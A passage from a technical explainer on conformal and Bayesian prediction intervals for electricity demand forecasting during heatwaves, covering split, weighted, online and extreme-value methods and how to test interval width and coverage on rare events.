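Post-hoc intervals are built from a finished model's errors on other days. Intervals of the simplest design do not react to unusual inputs, but those of several other designs do, contrary to an assumption behind the case for Bayesian networks.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a family of post-hoc methods that guarantee average coverage under stated assumptions. The basic version, *split conformal prediction*, builds a 90% interval in five steps:

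1. Divide the past days at random into a training set and a calibration set of $n$ days.
2. Fit the forecasting model $\hat f$ to the training set.
3. Give each calibration day a score, the size of its forecast error: $s_i = |y_i - \hat f(x_i)|$.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up. Call it $\hat q$.
5. For a new day with inputs $x$, issue the interval $\hat f(x) \pm \hat q$.

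With 99 calibration days, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest error. The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the 99 calibration days and the new day is equally probable. The new day's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. With probability 90% it is among the 90 smallest, which is exactly when demand falls inside the interval. This argument assumes nothing about the model, so a bad network gets wide intervals, but they still cover 90% of outcomes on average.

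That average is over possible calibration sets as well as days. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) gives the distribution of the coverage from a single calibration set. By its formula, the standard deviation of that coverage is about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration days and about 1 point with 999.

The interval's centre moves with the weather, but its half-width $\hat q$ is the same every day. In the earlier example of a PJM-sized grid, errors have a standard deviation of 2.24 GW on ordinary days and 3.61 GW in heatwaves. If heatwaves make up 5% of days and there is plenty of calibration data, the half-width is 3.8 GW. This covers 91% of ordinary days and 71% of heatwave days, or 90% of all days. Covering 90% of heatwave days would require a half-width of 5.9 GW. The guarantee would still hold if the interval missed on every heatwave day, provided that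 it covered 94.7% of the others.

Demand records are not quite exchangeable, because hot days come in runs and consumption drifts over the years. For daily river flows, Pasche and colleagues judge that short-term dependence between scores probably does little harm to average coverage. Drift is more serious, as the data-centre forecasts with 63% coverage showed. A record heatwave alone does not violate exchangeability, because one of any 1,000 days has to be the hottest, and it may be the new one. The guarantee can hold exactly even if every record-breaking day falls outside its interval.

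### Why no method can promise 90% for every input

An operator would prefer *conditional coverage*, a 90% chance of being inside the interval for each possible set of inputs:

$$P\left(Y \in C(x) \mid X = x\right) \ge 0.9 \quad \text{for every } x.$$

No method can guarantee coverage for each individual input with useful intervals unless it makes assumptions about the distribution of the data. Lei and Wasserman proved a result of this kind in 2014, and Barber and colleagues extended it in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021).

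A thought experiment shows why. A full description of a day's weather never repeats exactly. Two grids could be identical except that demand on the second is 50 GW higher in a tiny neighbourhood around one such description. If the neighbourhood is small enough, the two grids almost certainly have the same past records, so any method gives both the same interval. That interval must include both levels of demand to meet the guarantee on both grids. The same argument holds for any number in place of 50 GW, so no finite interval is wide enough to guarantee coverage on both.

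Avoiding this problem requires an assumption, such as that demand changes smoothly with temperature. The Gaussian process in the previous section makes this assumption through its length scale. A Bayesian forecaster's interval for 42°C therefore depends on a prior, while a conformal forecaster needs no prior but has no guarantee at 42°C specifically.

A guarantee is still possible for a group of days chosen in advance. If the forecaster calibrates on heatwave days alone, the interval covers 90% of heatwave days on average, provided that future heatwave days are exchangeable with past ones. A finite interval requires at least nine past heatwave days. With eight, step 4 would need the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so by convention the interval is infinitely wide. But the guarantee is only an average over all heatwave days, so it could hold even if the interval covered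 most days at 36°C and none at 42°C.

### Widths that depend on the inputs

*Conformalized quantile regression* (CQR) starts from a model that already outputs a range, usually one trained with the pinball loss. If $\hat q_{0.05}(x)$ and $\hat q_{0.95}(x)$ are the model's 5% and 95% quantiles, the score is

$$s(x,y) = \max\{\hat q_{0.05}(x) - y,\; y - \hat q_{0.95}(x)\}.$$

The calibration score is positive when demand lies outside the network's range and negative when it lies inside. The forecaster takes the same quantile of these scores as before and extends the range by that amount at each end. Suppose the network's range is 146 to 152 GW on a mild day and 154 to 166 GW on a hot one, and the quantile is 0.7 GW. The final half-widths are then 3.7 and 6.7 GW.

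A post-hoc interval can widen in a heatwave if the network learned from past hot days to widen its range. The conformal correction is the same every day, so beyond the hottest training day, the width depends on how the network extrapolates. Models built from decision trees are an extreme case because their output stays constant outside the training range. A tree model trained on days up to 37°C may well issue the same width at 42°C as at 37°C.

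CQR can fail to widen even for rare inputs inside the training range. In *CREDO*, Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 12 standard regression datasets. They mapped the test inputs in two dimensions and labelled the 5% most isolated relative to their neighbours as outliers. In six datasets, CQR's intervals were narrower on the outliers than on the most typical fifth of the inputs. Its coverage of outliers ranged from 79% to 91%, against a target of 90%.

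A simulation in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem more clearly. The data have two dense regions with little noise, separated by a sparser region with a lot of noise. The paper compares constant-width intervals with two adaptive conformal designs, whose width follows an estimate of the local spread. Both adaptive designs widened in the middle of the noisy region but stayed narrow at its edges, where there were almost no points to estimate the spread from. The noise at the edges was as high as in the middle, so the intervals there should have been wider. If the noise had been low, wider intervals would have been too wide, and there were hardly enough points to tell whether it was high or low.

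### Weighting calibration days by their similarity

*Weighted conformal prediction* gives some calibration days more weight than others. It suits *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes but demand still responds to them in the same way. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in *Conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2019) that the average guarantee still holds if each day's weight is the density ratio, which is how common its inputs are under the new conditions divided by how common they were under the old ones.

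The new day also gets a weight. Its score is unknown, so the calculation treats it as infinite. If the new day's share of the total weight exceeds 10%, the 90% quantile is infinite and so is the interval.

Suppose every day in the coming period will be hotter than 38°C, and the calibration set contains eight such days, all equally representative. These eight days and the new day get equal weights, and milder days get zero. The new day's share of the total weight is one ninth, or 11%, so the interval is infinite. With 20 hot days, its share would be under 5%, and the half-width would be the 19th smallest of their 20 errors.

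An infinite interval does not help an operator decide how much reserve to hold, but it is a clear warning that there are too few comparable days to support a 90% interval. The warning depends only on the inputs, so it is available before any forecast error occurs. The blanket statement about post-hoc methods is therefore wrong.

The guarantee assumes a known density ratio, but forecasters have to estimate it, and the estimate is least reliable where past days are scarce. Reweighting old errors also does not help if the response to the weather has changed. Pasche and colleagues caution that such changes might need other solutions.

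The weights can also be based on a simpler measure of similarity. For river flow, Pasche and colleagues gave the most weight to calibration days from the same part of the year, and the resulting correction was larger in late summer than in winter. A demand forecaster could do the same, but a correction based only on the calendar would be the same for a record-breaking July day as for an ordinary one.

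### Correcting the interval as outcomes arrive

*Online conformal prediction* does not need exchangeability. It adds padding $c$ to both ends of an existing interval and adjusts the padding after each outcome. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, use a rule of this form:

$$c_{\text{new}} = c_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(\text{err} - 0.1).$$

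Here $\text{err}$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and $\eta$ is the step size. A miss raises the padding by 0.9 steps and a hit lowers it by 0.1 steps, so nine hits cancel one miss. Adding up the updates over $T$ forecasts gives

$$\text{share of misses} = 0.1 + \frac{c_{\text{end}} - c_{\text{start}}}{\eta\,T}.$$

As long as the padding stays within bounds, the last term shrinks towards zero, however the weather or the grid changes. If the padding never moves by more than 5 GW and the step is 0.5 GW, coverage over a year of daily forecasts is within 2.7 percentage points of 90%.

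The guarantee still applies to the year as a whole, while a heatwave lasts only a few days. With a step of 0.5 GW, each miss adds 0.45 GW of padding. If a heatwave requires 2 GW more padding, the correction takes five misses, so with one forecast a day, a four-day heatwave ends before the correction is complete.

Delays make this worse. Suppose the heatwave runs from Tuesday to Friday. The forecast for Wednesday goes out on Tuesday, before Tuesday's outcome is complete, so Tuesday's miss first affects the interval for Thursday. By Friday the padding has grown by only 0.9 GW. If the heatwave lasted long enough for the full correction of 2.25 GW, the padding would then be too large and would need 45 hits in a row to come back down.

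A step of 2.5 GW would fix the shortfall after one miss. But a 90% interval should miss on about three days a month in ordinary weather, and each of those misses would unnecessarily add 2.25 GW to both sides. A forecaster could also use the same padding for all 24 hours, so that several misses on the first hot day would all widen it. The correction would be faster, but still too late for that day. Online methods react to errors, so they don't provide the reaction to the weather forecast that the operator needs.

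Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Error-Quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series*, point out that the standard rule responds in the same way to a near miss and a huge one. This is part of the reason it adapts slowly. They add a term that depends on the distance between the error and the current threshold. On half-hourly demand in New South Wales, with a simple autoregressive forecaster, this cut the average interval width by 12% compared with the standard rule, and both methods covered 90% of outcomes.

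The added term is deliberately small, at most about 0.22 steps with the paper's default scaling. It shrinks again for very large errors so that one anomaly does not distort later intervals. In the heatwave example, with the step fixed at 0.5 GW, the correction would take four misses instead of five. Wu and colleagues also scale the step to the range of recent errors, which would speed up the correction further after a large miss. Their results are averages over the whole series, so they do not show how the intervals behave on the first hot days.

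Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, simulated an abrupt change in the size of forecast errors and tested six online methods on it. Overall coverage was between 89.7% and 90.3%, but all six methods lost coverage for a while after errors grew. In the worst stretch of 500 forecasts, average coverage ranged from 84.8% to 88.8% across the methods. Because 500 daily forecasts span more than 16 months, coverage in the first few days after the change was probably much lower. Asch and colleagues also note that the long-run guarantee does not extend to extremes. In their tests on AI weather models, the correction improved coverage of extreme weather but left it below 90%.

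### Very high confidence levels

Some decisions require an interval that misses the outcome far less often than one day in ten. Split conformal prediction needs at least 999 calibration days to produce a finite 99.9% interval, and at least 9,999 for a finite 99.99% interval.

Pasche and colleagues get finite intervals from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the tails of distributions. For most distributions, the part above a high threshold $u$ approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$. The method fits this distribution to the largest calibration scores, often the top 5%, and reads off the quantile it needs. If $p$ is the share of scores above the threshold and $\alpha$ is the permitted failure rate, the estimate is

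$$u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right].$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration days have errors above 4 GW, and $\sigma$ is 1 GW. For a 99.99% interval, $p/\alpha$ is 500. A shape of 0.1 gives a half-width of 12.6 GW, and a shape of 0.2 gives 16.3 GW. Fifty errors are too few to tell these shapes apart with any confidence, so Pasche and colleagues use the upper end of a confidence interval around the estimate rather than the estimate itself.

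They tested the method on the river Aare in Bern, with ten years of calibration data and 38 years of test data. At the 99.99% level, one would expect about 1.4 days above the upper limit over the test period. Ordinary conformal intervals were infinite at this level. The new intervals were finite and met their coverage targets with every forecasting model tried. In simulations, they were often wider than necessary at the less extreme levels.

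Because the method extrapolates beyond the data, it has no finite-sample guarantee. Pasche and colleagues explain that no method could have one in this setting without further assumptions about the distribution. They also left out all the river data after 1999 because of a major distribution shift.

The difference between extreme confidence levels and extreme weather also matters for a grid. The Pareto fit extrapolates to errors larger than any in the calibration set, but it does not use tomorrow's temperature. If the underlying model fails to widen its range at 42°C, the correction adds the same amount as on other days at that time of year.

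### Putting epistemic uncertainty inside the conformal procedure

Debnath and Mia compare their Bayesian network with a conformal baseline, but a forecaster can combine the two. The simplest way is to divide each calibration error by the standard deviation $\hat\sigma(x)$ that the Bayesian model predicts for that day. The interval is then $\hat f(x) \pm \hat q\,\hat\sigma(x)$, where $\hat q$ is now the 90% quantile of the scaled errors.

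On the example grid, a model that correctly predicts standard deviations of 2.24 GW on ordinary days and 3.61 GW during heatwaves gets half-widths of 3.7 and 5.9 GW. If it predicts half the correct value every day, $\hat q$ doubles and the intervals stay the same. But if it predicts 2.24 GW for heatwaves too, the half-width is again 3.8 GW every day. Calibration can correct the overall scale of a model's uncertainty, but it cannot add a difference between ordinary days and heatwaves that the model didn't predict.

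Some researchers have used the spread from Monte Carlo dropout in $\hat\sigma(x)$. In the earlier one-weight example, that spread is zero at 30°C, so scaling by it alone would give a zero-width interval on the most typical summer day.

**EPICSCORE**, the method from *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*, replaces the single scale with a Bayesian model of the errors themselves:

1. Train the forecasting model, then divide the calibration days into two parts.
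2. On the first part, fit a Bayesian model that predicts the distribution of the score from the inputs. Averaging over its posterior gives a cumulative distribution $F(s \mid x, D)$, where $D$ is the data from this part.
3. On the second part, replace each score with its position in the predicted distribution, a number between 0 and 1. Take the 90% quantile of these positions and call it $t$.
4. For a new day, include every level of demand whose score is at most $F^{-1}(t \mid x, D)$.

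If the Bayesian model tends to underestimate errors, $t$ might be 0.93. The half-width is then the 93% quantile of the model's predicted distribution of error size for that day, perhaps 3.8 GW in mild weather and 7 GW in a heatwave. Average coverage is at least 90% even if the Bayesian model is poor, because step 3 is ordinary split conformal prediction with a different score.

Cabezas and colleagues compared EPICSCORE with other conformal methods on 13 datasets, using the interval score. With quantile regression as the starting point, the version based on a neural network with Monte Carlo dropout was best or statistically tied for best on 12 datasets. The gains over CQR varied by dataset, with a 24% gain on data from wave-energy converters and none on school test results. Cabezas and colleagues took all the test points from the same random split as the training data and left distribution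 shift to future work.

**CREDO** adds epistemic uncertainty to the interval before calibration. It draws many parameter settings from a Bayesian model's posterior, and each draw gives its own 5% and 95% quantiles for the new day. The method discards the most extreme endpoints, then forms an envelope from the lowest remaining lower endpoint to the highest remaining upper endpoint. The envelope is wide where the draws disagree. A split conformal step then widens it by the same amount $\hat\tau$ at both ends, or narrows it if $\hat\tau$ is negative.

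The width therefore splits into three parts:

$$\text{width} = \text{average width of one draw} + \text{extra width of the envelope} + 2\hat\tau.$$

Suppose a single draw's interval averages 6.6 GW wide on both a mild day and a heatwave day, while the envelope is 7.6 GW wide on the mild day and 12 GW in the heatwave. If such envelopes cover more than 90% of calibration days, $\hat\tau$ might be −0.3 GW, which trims 0.3 GW from each end and leaves final widths of 7.0 and 11.4 GW. The operator can see that disagreement between the draws accounts for 5.4 GW of the heatwave interval. In this example, the conformal step also narrows the intervals on ordinary days, which offsets some of the extra width in the heatwave.

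An adaptive version of CREDO measures how far the new input lies from its nearest neighbours in the training set and discards fewer endpoints when that distance is large. This adds some of the sensitivity to distance that the Bayesian posterior may lack. But it can only keep existing draws, so if they all agree at 42°C, keeping every one does not widen the interval.

The table gives averages over the 12 datasets, calculated from the results that Cabezas and colleagues report for each. UACQR-S is an earlier method that scales CQR's correction by the disagreement within an ensemble. The width ratio divides the average width on outliers by the average width on the most typical inputs.

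| Method | Underlying model | Width ratio | Coverage of outliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CQR | Decision trees | 1.02 | 86% |
| EPICSCORE | Decision trees | 1.07 | 87% |
| UACQR-S | Decision trees | 1.06 | 88% |
| CREDO | Bayesian neural network | 1.15 | 90% |

CREDO does best, but it runs on a neural network and the other methods run on trees, so the comparison changes both the method and the underlying model. Among the methods that share the tree model, adding epistemic uncertainty raised the coverage of outliers by only one or two percentage points on average. CREDO also did not widen its intervals for outliers on every dataset. On the one dataset from power systems, they were 4% narrower than for typical inputs, and CREDO covered 88% of the outliers, against 91% for CQR.

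These outliers are rare inputs from the same source as the training data, like a heatwave with precedents in the record. When the weather is outside the record, a hybrid's calibration step offers no guarantee for that day, and the width of the hybrid's interval depends on the same priors and approximations as any other Bayesian interval. The hybrid does give the forecaster correct average coverage on days like those in the calibration set, and a width that can respond to new inputs.

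## What a test of the claim must measure

Theory does not determine how wide an interval should be on a record-breaking day, so researchers have to test whether a Bayesian forecaster's intervals are the right width. Good coverage in heatwaves is not conclusive. A model might cover 90% of heatwave hours because it learned from past hot days that errors grow with temperature, or because its intervals are wide all year. For each step in the claim, the table gives a measurement and a result that would count against that step.

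| Link of the claim | Measurement | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The inputs are unfamiliar | Distance of each test input from the training data | The extreme days have close neighbours in the training data |
| Epistemic uncertainty rises | Epistemic width as a function of distance | Width stays flat or falls as distance grows |
| It rises by enough | Coverage and width on the same events, with and without the epistemic part | Coverage is far from 90%, or just as good without the epistemic part |
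| Post-hoc intervals do not do the same | A simpler method tuned to the same average width | The simpler method covers the events equally well |
| The extra width improves decisions | Shortfalls and reserve costs under each set of intervals | Costs rise and shortfalls do not fall |

### Distance, width and two controls

A simple measure of unfamiliarity is the average distance from a test input to its few nearest training inputs. If the three hottest training days reached 37, 36 and 36°C, a day at 42°C is on average 5.7°C from them, and a day at 36.5°C is 0.5°C from them. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) describes this measure and a variant that compares values in the network's last hidden layer instead of the raw inputs. The variant depends on the network under test, so if a network compresses everything above 35°C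 into nearly the same internal state, the distance will be small even on a day unlike any in its training data. To compare methods, researchers need to use the same distance for all of them, based on a few weather and calendar variables.

Evaluators can then plot interval width against distance from the training data. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) calls an uncertainty estimate *distance-aware* if it always increases with this distance. *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) groups the test inputs of a wine dataset by distance and reports that the intervals widen with distance while coverage stays about the same. The claim predicts the same pattern for demand forecasts. Evaluators also need to plot epistemic uncertainty separately, because noise can widen the intervals too.

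A rising curve is still not enough, because detecting unusual inputs and estimating forecast errors are different tasks. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that the best possible score for detecting unusual inputs depends only on how common an input is in the new data and in the training data, not on the forecast error. Epistemic variance estimates the *regret*, the model's excess error over the best possible predictor. With squared error, if true mean demand for a given set of inputs is 160 GW and the model forecasts 157 GW, the regret is 9. They ranked fourteen methods on image datasets in which many people had labelled each picture, and some methods near the top for one task were near the bottom for the other.

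Two controls help separate these tasks. One uses familiar inputs with noisy outcomes, such as partly cloudy spring days on a grid with a lot of rooftop solar. The total interval should be wide on these days, but its epistemic part should be small because the record contains hundreds of them. If the epistemic part is also large, the method is counting noise as epistemic uncertainty.

A test should also include unfamiliar inputs with predictable outcomes. A 17°C day in January may have no precedent in a cold region, but demand could be easy to forecast because few people need heating or air conditioning. A much wider interval would lead the grid operator to buy reserves it doesn't need. One such day proves little, since a forecaster can't know beforehand that an unprecedented day will be easy. But if a method widens its intervals on many such days and the errors stay small, it is detecting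 novelty rather than estimating its own error.

### Removing the epistemic part and matching the width

Researchers can find out how much of the widening is epistemic by removing the epistemic part of the uncertainty and comparing the intervals with and without it. In a dropout network, they turn dropout off when forecasting. In an ensemble, they keep the average of the members' noise estimates and ignore the disagreement between members. Either step narrows the intervals, so they must recalibrate both versions to the same average coverage. Otherwise the full model may score better only because its intervals are wider.

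In the earlier example of a PJM-sized grid, the full model has half-widths of 3.7 GW on ordinary days and 5.9 GW in heatwaves. Its noise estimate is constant, so removing the epistemic part and recalibrating gives a half-width of 3.8 GW every day and 71% coverage in heatwaves. The epistemic part therefore accounts for all of the widening. If the network had instead learned that hot evenings are noisier, the model without the epistemic part might have half-widths of 3.7 and 5.7 GW. The epistemic part would then explain almost none of the widening, even though the full model's coverage would be the same.

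The same example shows why average width has to match. With heatwaves on 5% of days, the full model's average half-width is 3.8 GW, the same as the constant interval's, so its better heatwave coverage comes from having the width on the right days. But a constant interval is easy to beat, and an engineer could get the same result with a rule that uses 5.9 GW whenever the temperature forecast is in the top 5% for the month and 3.7 GW otherwise. A Bayesian model should have to beat a rule like this, or conformalized quantile regression, at equal average width. Its best chance is on days more extreme than any on record, where the engineer has no past errors to set the rule from.

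### Retraining without the extremes

Extreme days differ from ordinary days in temperature and noise, as well as in how familiar they are to the model. Researchers can isolate the effect of familiarity by training the same model with and without extreme events and testing both versions on the same days.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They removed every training sample with a tropical sea-level pressure below 988 hPa, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For a control, they removed the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each dataset from different starting weights and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

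The control networks did about as well as networks trained on everything, so the smaller dataset did not cause the errors. The networks trained without strong cyclones did just as well on ordinary weather but badly underestimated the Category 5 storms. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, Sun and colleagues ran five networks from 51 slightly different starting states, producing 255 forecasts. In every forecast, the storm weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa, whereas Category 5 in these data means below 970 hPa. They describe the model as "giving no signal that its forecast is inaccurate".

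Five networks with different starting weights are in effect a small deep ensemble, and here they all made the same mistake, so disagreement among them failed as a warning. This is only one case, and FourCastNet was not designed to estimate uncertainty, so the result does not show that ensembles fail in general.

For electricity demand, researchers could remove all days above 35°C from one model's training data and the same number of milder summer days from another's, then test both models on days above 35°C. The real noise on those days is the same for both models. If epistemic uncertainty responds to unfamiliarity, it should be larger in the model trained without the hot days. This test would expose the weakness of fixed-rate dropout, whose spread in the earlier one-weight example did not depend on the number of hot training days.

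Removing extremes from only one region's training data may not be enough. Sun and colleagues found that networks trained without strong cyclones in one ocean basin could still partly forecast them there, having learned from the other basins. A random split between training and test data is no substitute for deliberate removal, because both sets can contain similar extremes (*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, 2026). That paper withholds all 96 of its most extreme storm windows from training, including Hurricane Harvey. For post-hoc methods, the hot days must also be removed from the calibration set.

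### The forecaster's dilemma

Researchers also have to decide which days count as extreme. Picking the days with the highest demand makes even a perfect forecaster look bad.

Suppose an ideal forecaster issues the same correct distribution of demand every day, with a 90% interval that runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. On half of the days with demand in the top 10%, demand lies between the 90% and 95% quantiles, inside the interval. On the other half, it lies above the interval. Coverage is therefore 50% on these days and zero on days in the top 5%, even though the forecast could not be better.

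*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem and showed that scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes rewards exaggeration. In its simulation, one third of the variance in the outcome is predictable. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome to every forecast. Over all cases, the perfect forecaster has a CRPS of 0.46 and the extremist 2.05, where lower is better. For the top 5% of outcomes alone, the perfect forecaster has a CRPS of 0.96 and the extremist 0.79.

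The bias shrinks when outcomes are highly predictable. If the standard deviation of forecast errors is only 15% of that of demand, and everything is normally distributed, an ideal forecaster still covers about 89% of the top 10% of outcomes, although three quarters of the misses among them are above the interval. The bias is much larger for days that attract attention because something went wrong. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of people who ask about the forecast only after a shop has sold out of strawberries by midday. New England's 24 June 2025 is a similar case, which is another reason not to judge an interval by that day.

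According to Lerch and colleagues, grouping days by the forecast, or by other information available when the forecaster issues the interval, does not cause this problem. Debnath and Mia select runs of at least three days with temperatures extreme for the month, so their selection does not depend on demand. But the observed temperature is also partly an outcome. The temperature forecast is too low on a larger share of extremely hot days than of other days, so selecting by the temperature forecast is safer.

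### Scores and calibration checks for the tail

Researchers who care about extreme demand itself, whatever the weather, can keep every day in the test and change the score. The CRPS has an equivalent form as an integral over levels of demand, and the *threshold-weighted CRPS* keeps only the part above a threshold $r$:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}_r(F,y) = \int_r^\infty \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz.$$

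Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$. The threshold must come from past data, such as the highest demand in the training years. On average, no forecast scores better than the true distribution.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the score with a temperature record of 40°C and a forecast that follows a normal distribution with mean 41°C and standard deviation 1°C. If the temperature reaches 43°C, the score is 1.45. If it reaches only 38°C, the score is 0.60, because the forecast gave probability to a record that did not happen. An alarmist forecast centred on 44°C would score 0.60 in the first case and 3.44 in the second. If these were the only two possible outcomes, the alarmist forecast would have the better (lower) expected score only if 43°C had a probability above 77%. A test restricted to record-breaking days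 would leave out the 3.44.

In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the threshold-weighted CRPS restores the correct ranking, with 0.018 for the perfect forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist. The ordinary CRPS is still necessary because the weighted version ignores differences below the threshold. The choice of days and scores also matters in the dispute about whether AI models can forecast record-breaking weather. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) therefore fix their thresholds from earlier climate data in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*.

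A good score does not guarantee reliable probabilities for extremes. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, propose two checks above a high threshold $t$. The *occurrence ratio* compares how often outcomes exceed the threshold with how often the forecasts implied they would:

$$\frac{\text{number of outcomes above } t}{\text{sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding } t}.$$

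If the probabilities of demand above 155 GW add up to 20 days over two years, and demand exceeds that level on 30 days, the ratio is 1.5 and the forecasts understate the risk. The other check concerns severity. For each outcome $y$ above the threshold, it calculates

$$z = \frac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)},$$

the outcome's position within the part of the forecast distribution above $t$. These positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 1, exceedances are larger than the forecasts implied. Looking only at days above the threshold is safe here, because the forecast distribution is cut off at the same point. The ideal forecaster with 50% coverage on high-demand days would pass.

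Allen and colleagues applied the checks to one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They corrected the same weather forecasts once with a logistic distribution and once with a generalised extreme value distribution. The logistic version had an average CRPS about 1% better and would have appeared reliable under ordinary checks. But its tails were too light, and its probabilities for heavy rain were very inaccurate. The extreme value version was much better calibrated for heavy rain. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training loss to try to prevent this failure.

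A forecaster who issues the long-run distribution of demand every day passes both checks for tail calibration but gives no warning of a heatwave. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the checks within groups of similar cases. For demand, the groups could be bands of forecast temperature, but the hottest band will contain very few days.

### How much data a few heatwaves contain

A two-year test has 17,520 hours. If 8% are extreme, within the range of 6.2% to 9.8% that Debnath and Mia report across their grids, the test has about 1,400 extreme hours, but these amount to only 58 days, or perhaps 15 separate events. The standard error of a 90% coverage figure from $N$ independent observations is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/N}$.

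| What is independent | Number | Standard error of 90% coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours | 1,400 | 0.8 percentage points |
| Days | 58 | 3.9 points |
| Events | 15 | 7.7 points |

The last row is too pessimistic, because it assumes that an interval covers either every hour of an event or none. But even if misses in any two hours of the same event have a correlation of only 0.1, and misses in different events are independent, the standard error is about 2.6 points, more than three times the figure for independent hours. Adding more grids has limited benefit, because a single heatwave can cover Germany, France and Britain at once.

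Coverage of 65% is more than three standard errors below 90%, even when only separate events count as independent, so chance is a poor explanation. Coverage of 85% could easily be due to chance.

Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, the source of the fixed-width interval for New England, work out how much coverage fluctuates when forecast errors are correlated over time. They study split conformal intervals with $n$ calibration hours followed directly by $m$ test hours. Their central limit theorem shows that if the dependence fades fast enough, the coverage in the test period is approximately normal around 90% with standard error

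$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}}.$$

The calibration and test periods both contribute to the standard error of coverage, because the calibration data determine the interval. $\sigma$ is 0.3 if misses are independent from hour to hour and larger if they cluster. Zhai and colleagues estimate $\sigma^2$ by dividing the calibration period into blocks and multiplying the block length by the variance of the block coverages. With 424-hour blocks, independent misses would give block coverage a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the standard deviation is 5 points, $\sigma$ is about 1.03. With that $\sigma$ and a year each for calibration and testing, the standard error of coverage is 1.6 points instead of 0.45.

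Ignoring the dependence between hours produces too many false alarms. In two simulated series with correct 90% intervals, a test that treated the hours as exchangeable rejected the intervals' coverage 16% and 32% of the time at the largest sample size, instead of the intended 5%.

For New England, Zhai and colleagues used 2023 data to fit a calendar correction to the grid operator's forecasts, 2024 data to calibrate the intervals and 2025 data to test them. Calibration gave the intervals a half-width of 548.66 MW. In 2025, they contained demand in 7,987 of the 8,758 hours with data. Coverage for the full year was between 91.18% and 91.20%, depending on the two missing hours.

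The errors stayed correlated for so long that the normal approximation might not hold. Zhai and colleagues therefore used *block sampling*. They repeated the whole procedure on 7,913 pairs of adjacent 424-hour windows within 2024, calibrating on one window and testing on the next, then rescaled the results to a full year. If true coverage is 90%, the two methods give very different ranges for the coverage one should expect to see:

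| Assumption about the hours | 95% range for one year's coverage | Is 91.2% unusual? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchangeable | 89.11% to 90.89% | Yes |
| Dependent, by block sampling | 84.36% to 93.47% | No |

A full year of hourly data is therefore not enough to distinguish 90% coverage from 85%. The wider range is about what 330 independent observations a year would give, or roughly one a day, rather than 8,760. The 3.9 points for 58 independent days are therefore a more realistic guide than the 0.8 points for independent hours. The analysis also assumes that the errors' statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and it treats the year as a whole, so it gives no coverage figure for heatwaves.

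Comparing two methods on the same events can be much more precise than estimating the coverage of either one. A heatwave that is hard for one method is usually hard for the other, so the shared difficulty cancels when one coverage is subtracted from the other. Suppose each method's coverage varies between events with a standard deviation of 30 points, as in the row for 15 independent events. If the two methods' coverages have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their difference is 3.5 points. It would be 11 points if the methods were tested on separate sets of 15 events. The advantage is smaller if the methods tend to miss different events.

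The usual tool is the *Diebold–Mariano test*, which divides the average difference in score between two forecasts by its standard error. Scores such as the interval score are more informative than coverage, which treats a miss of 10 MW and a miss of 3,000 MW alike. The standard error must allow for correlation between errors over time. For forecasts $k$ hours ahead, a common version allows for correlation between errors up to $k-1$ hours apart, which is 23 hours for a day-ahead forecast. That is too short for a four-day heatwave, so it is safer to average the score differences within each event first.

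Weighting scores toward the tail does not make up for missing data. When Lerch and colleagues compared a correct forecast with one whose tails were too heavy, tests using tail-weighted scores were generally no better at detecting the difference than tests using ordinary scores. A paired test also does not establish the absolute level of coverage. A Bayesian model can clearly beat a simpler method on 15 heatwaves while its own coverage could be anywhere from 80% to 95%.

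## Controlled experiments on uncertainty outside the training data

Researchers who control a model's training data can compare its uncertainty on familiar and unfamiliar inputs without waiting for a record heatwave. In most of the experiments below, epistemic uncertainty rises outside the training data, but by less than the errors do. The most uncertain forecasts are also the least accurate in some experiments but not in others.

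### From damaged pictures to unfamiliar climates

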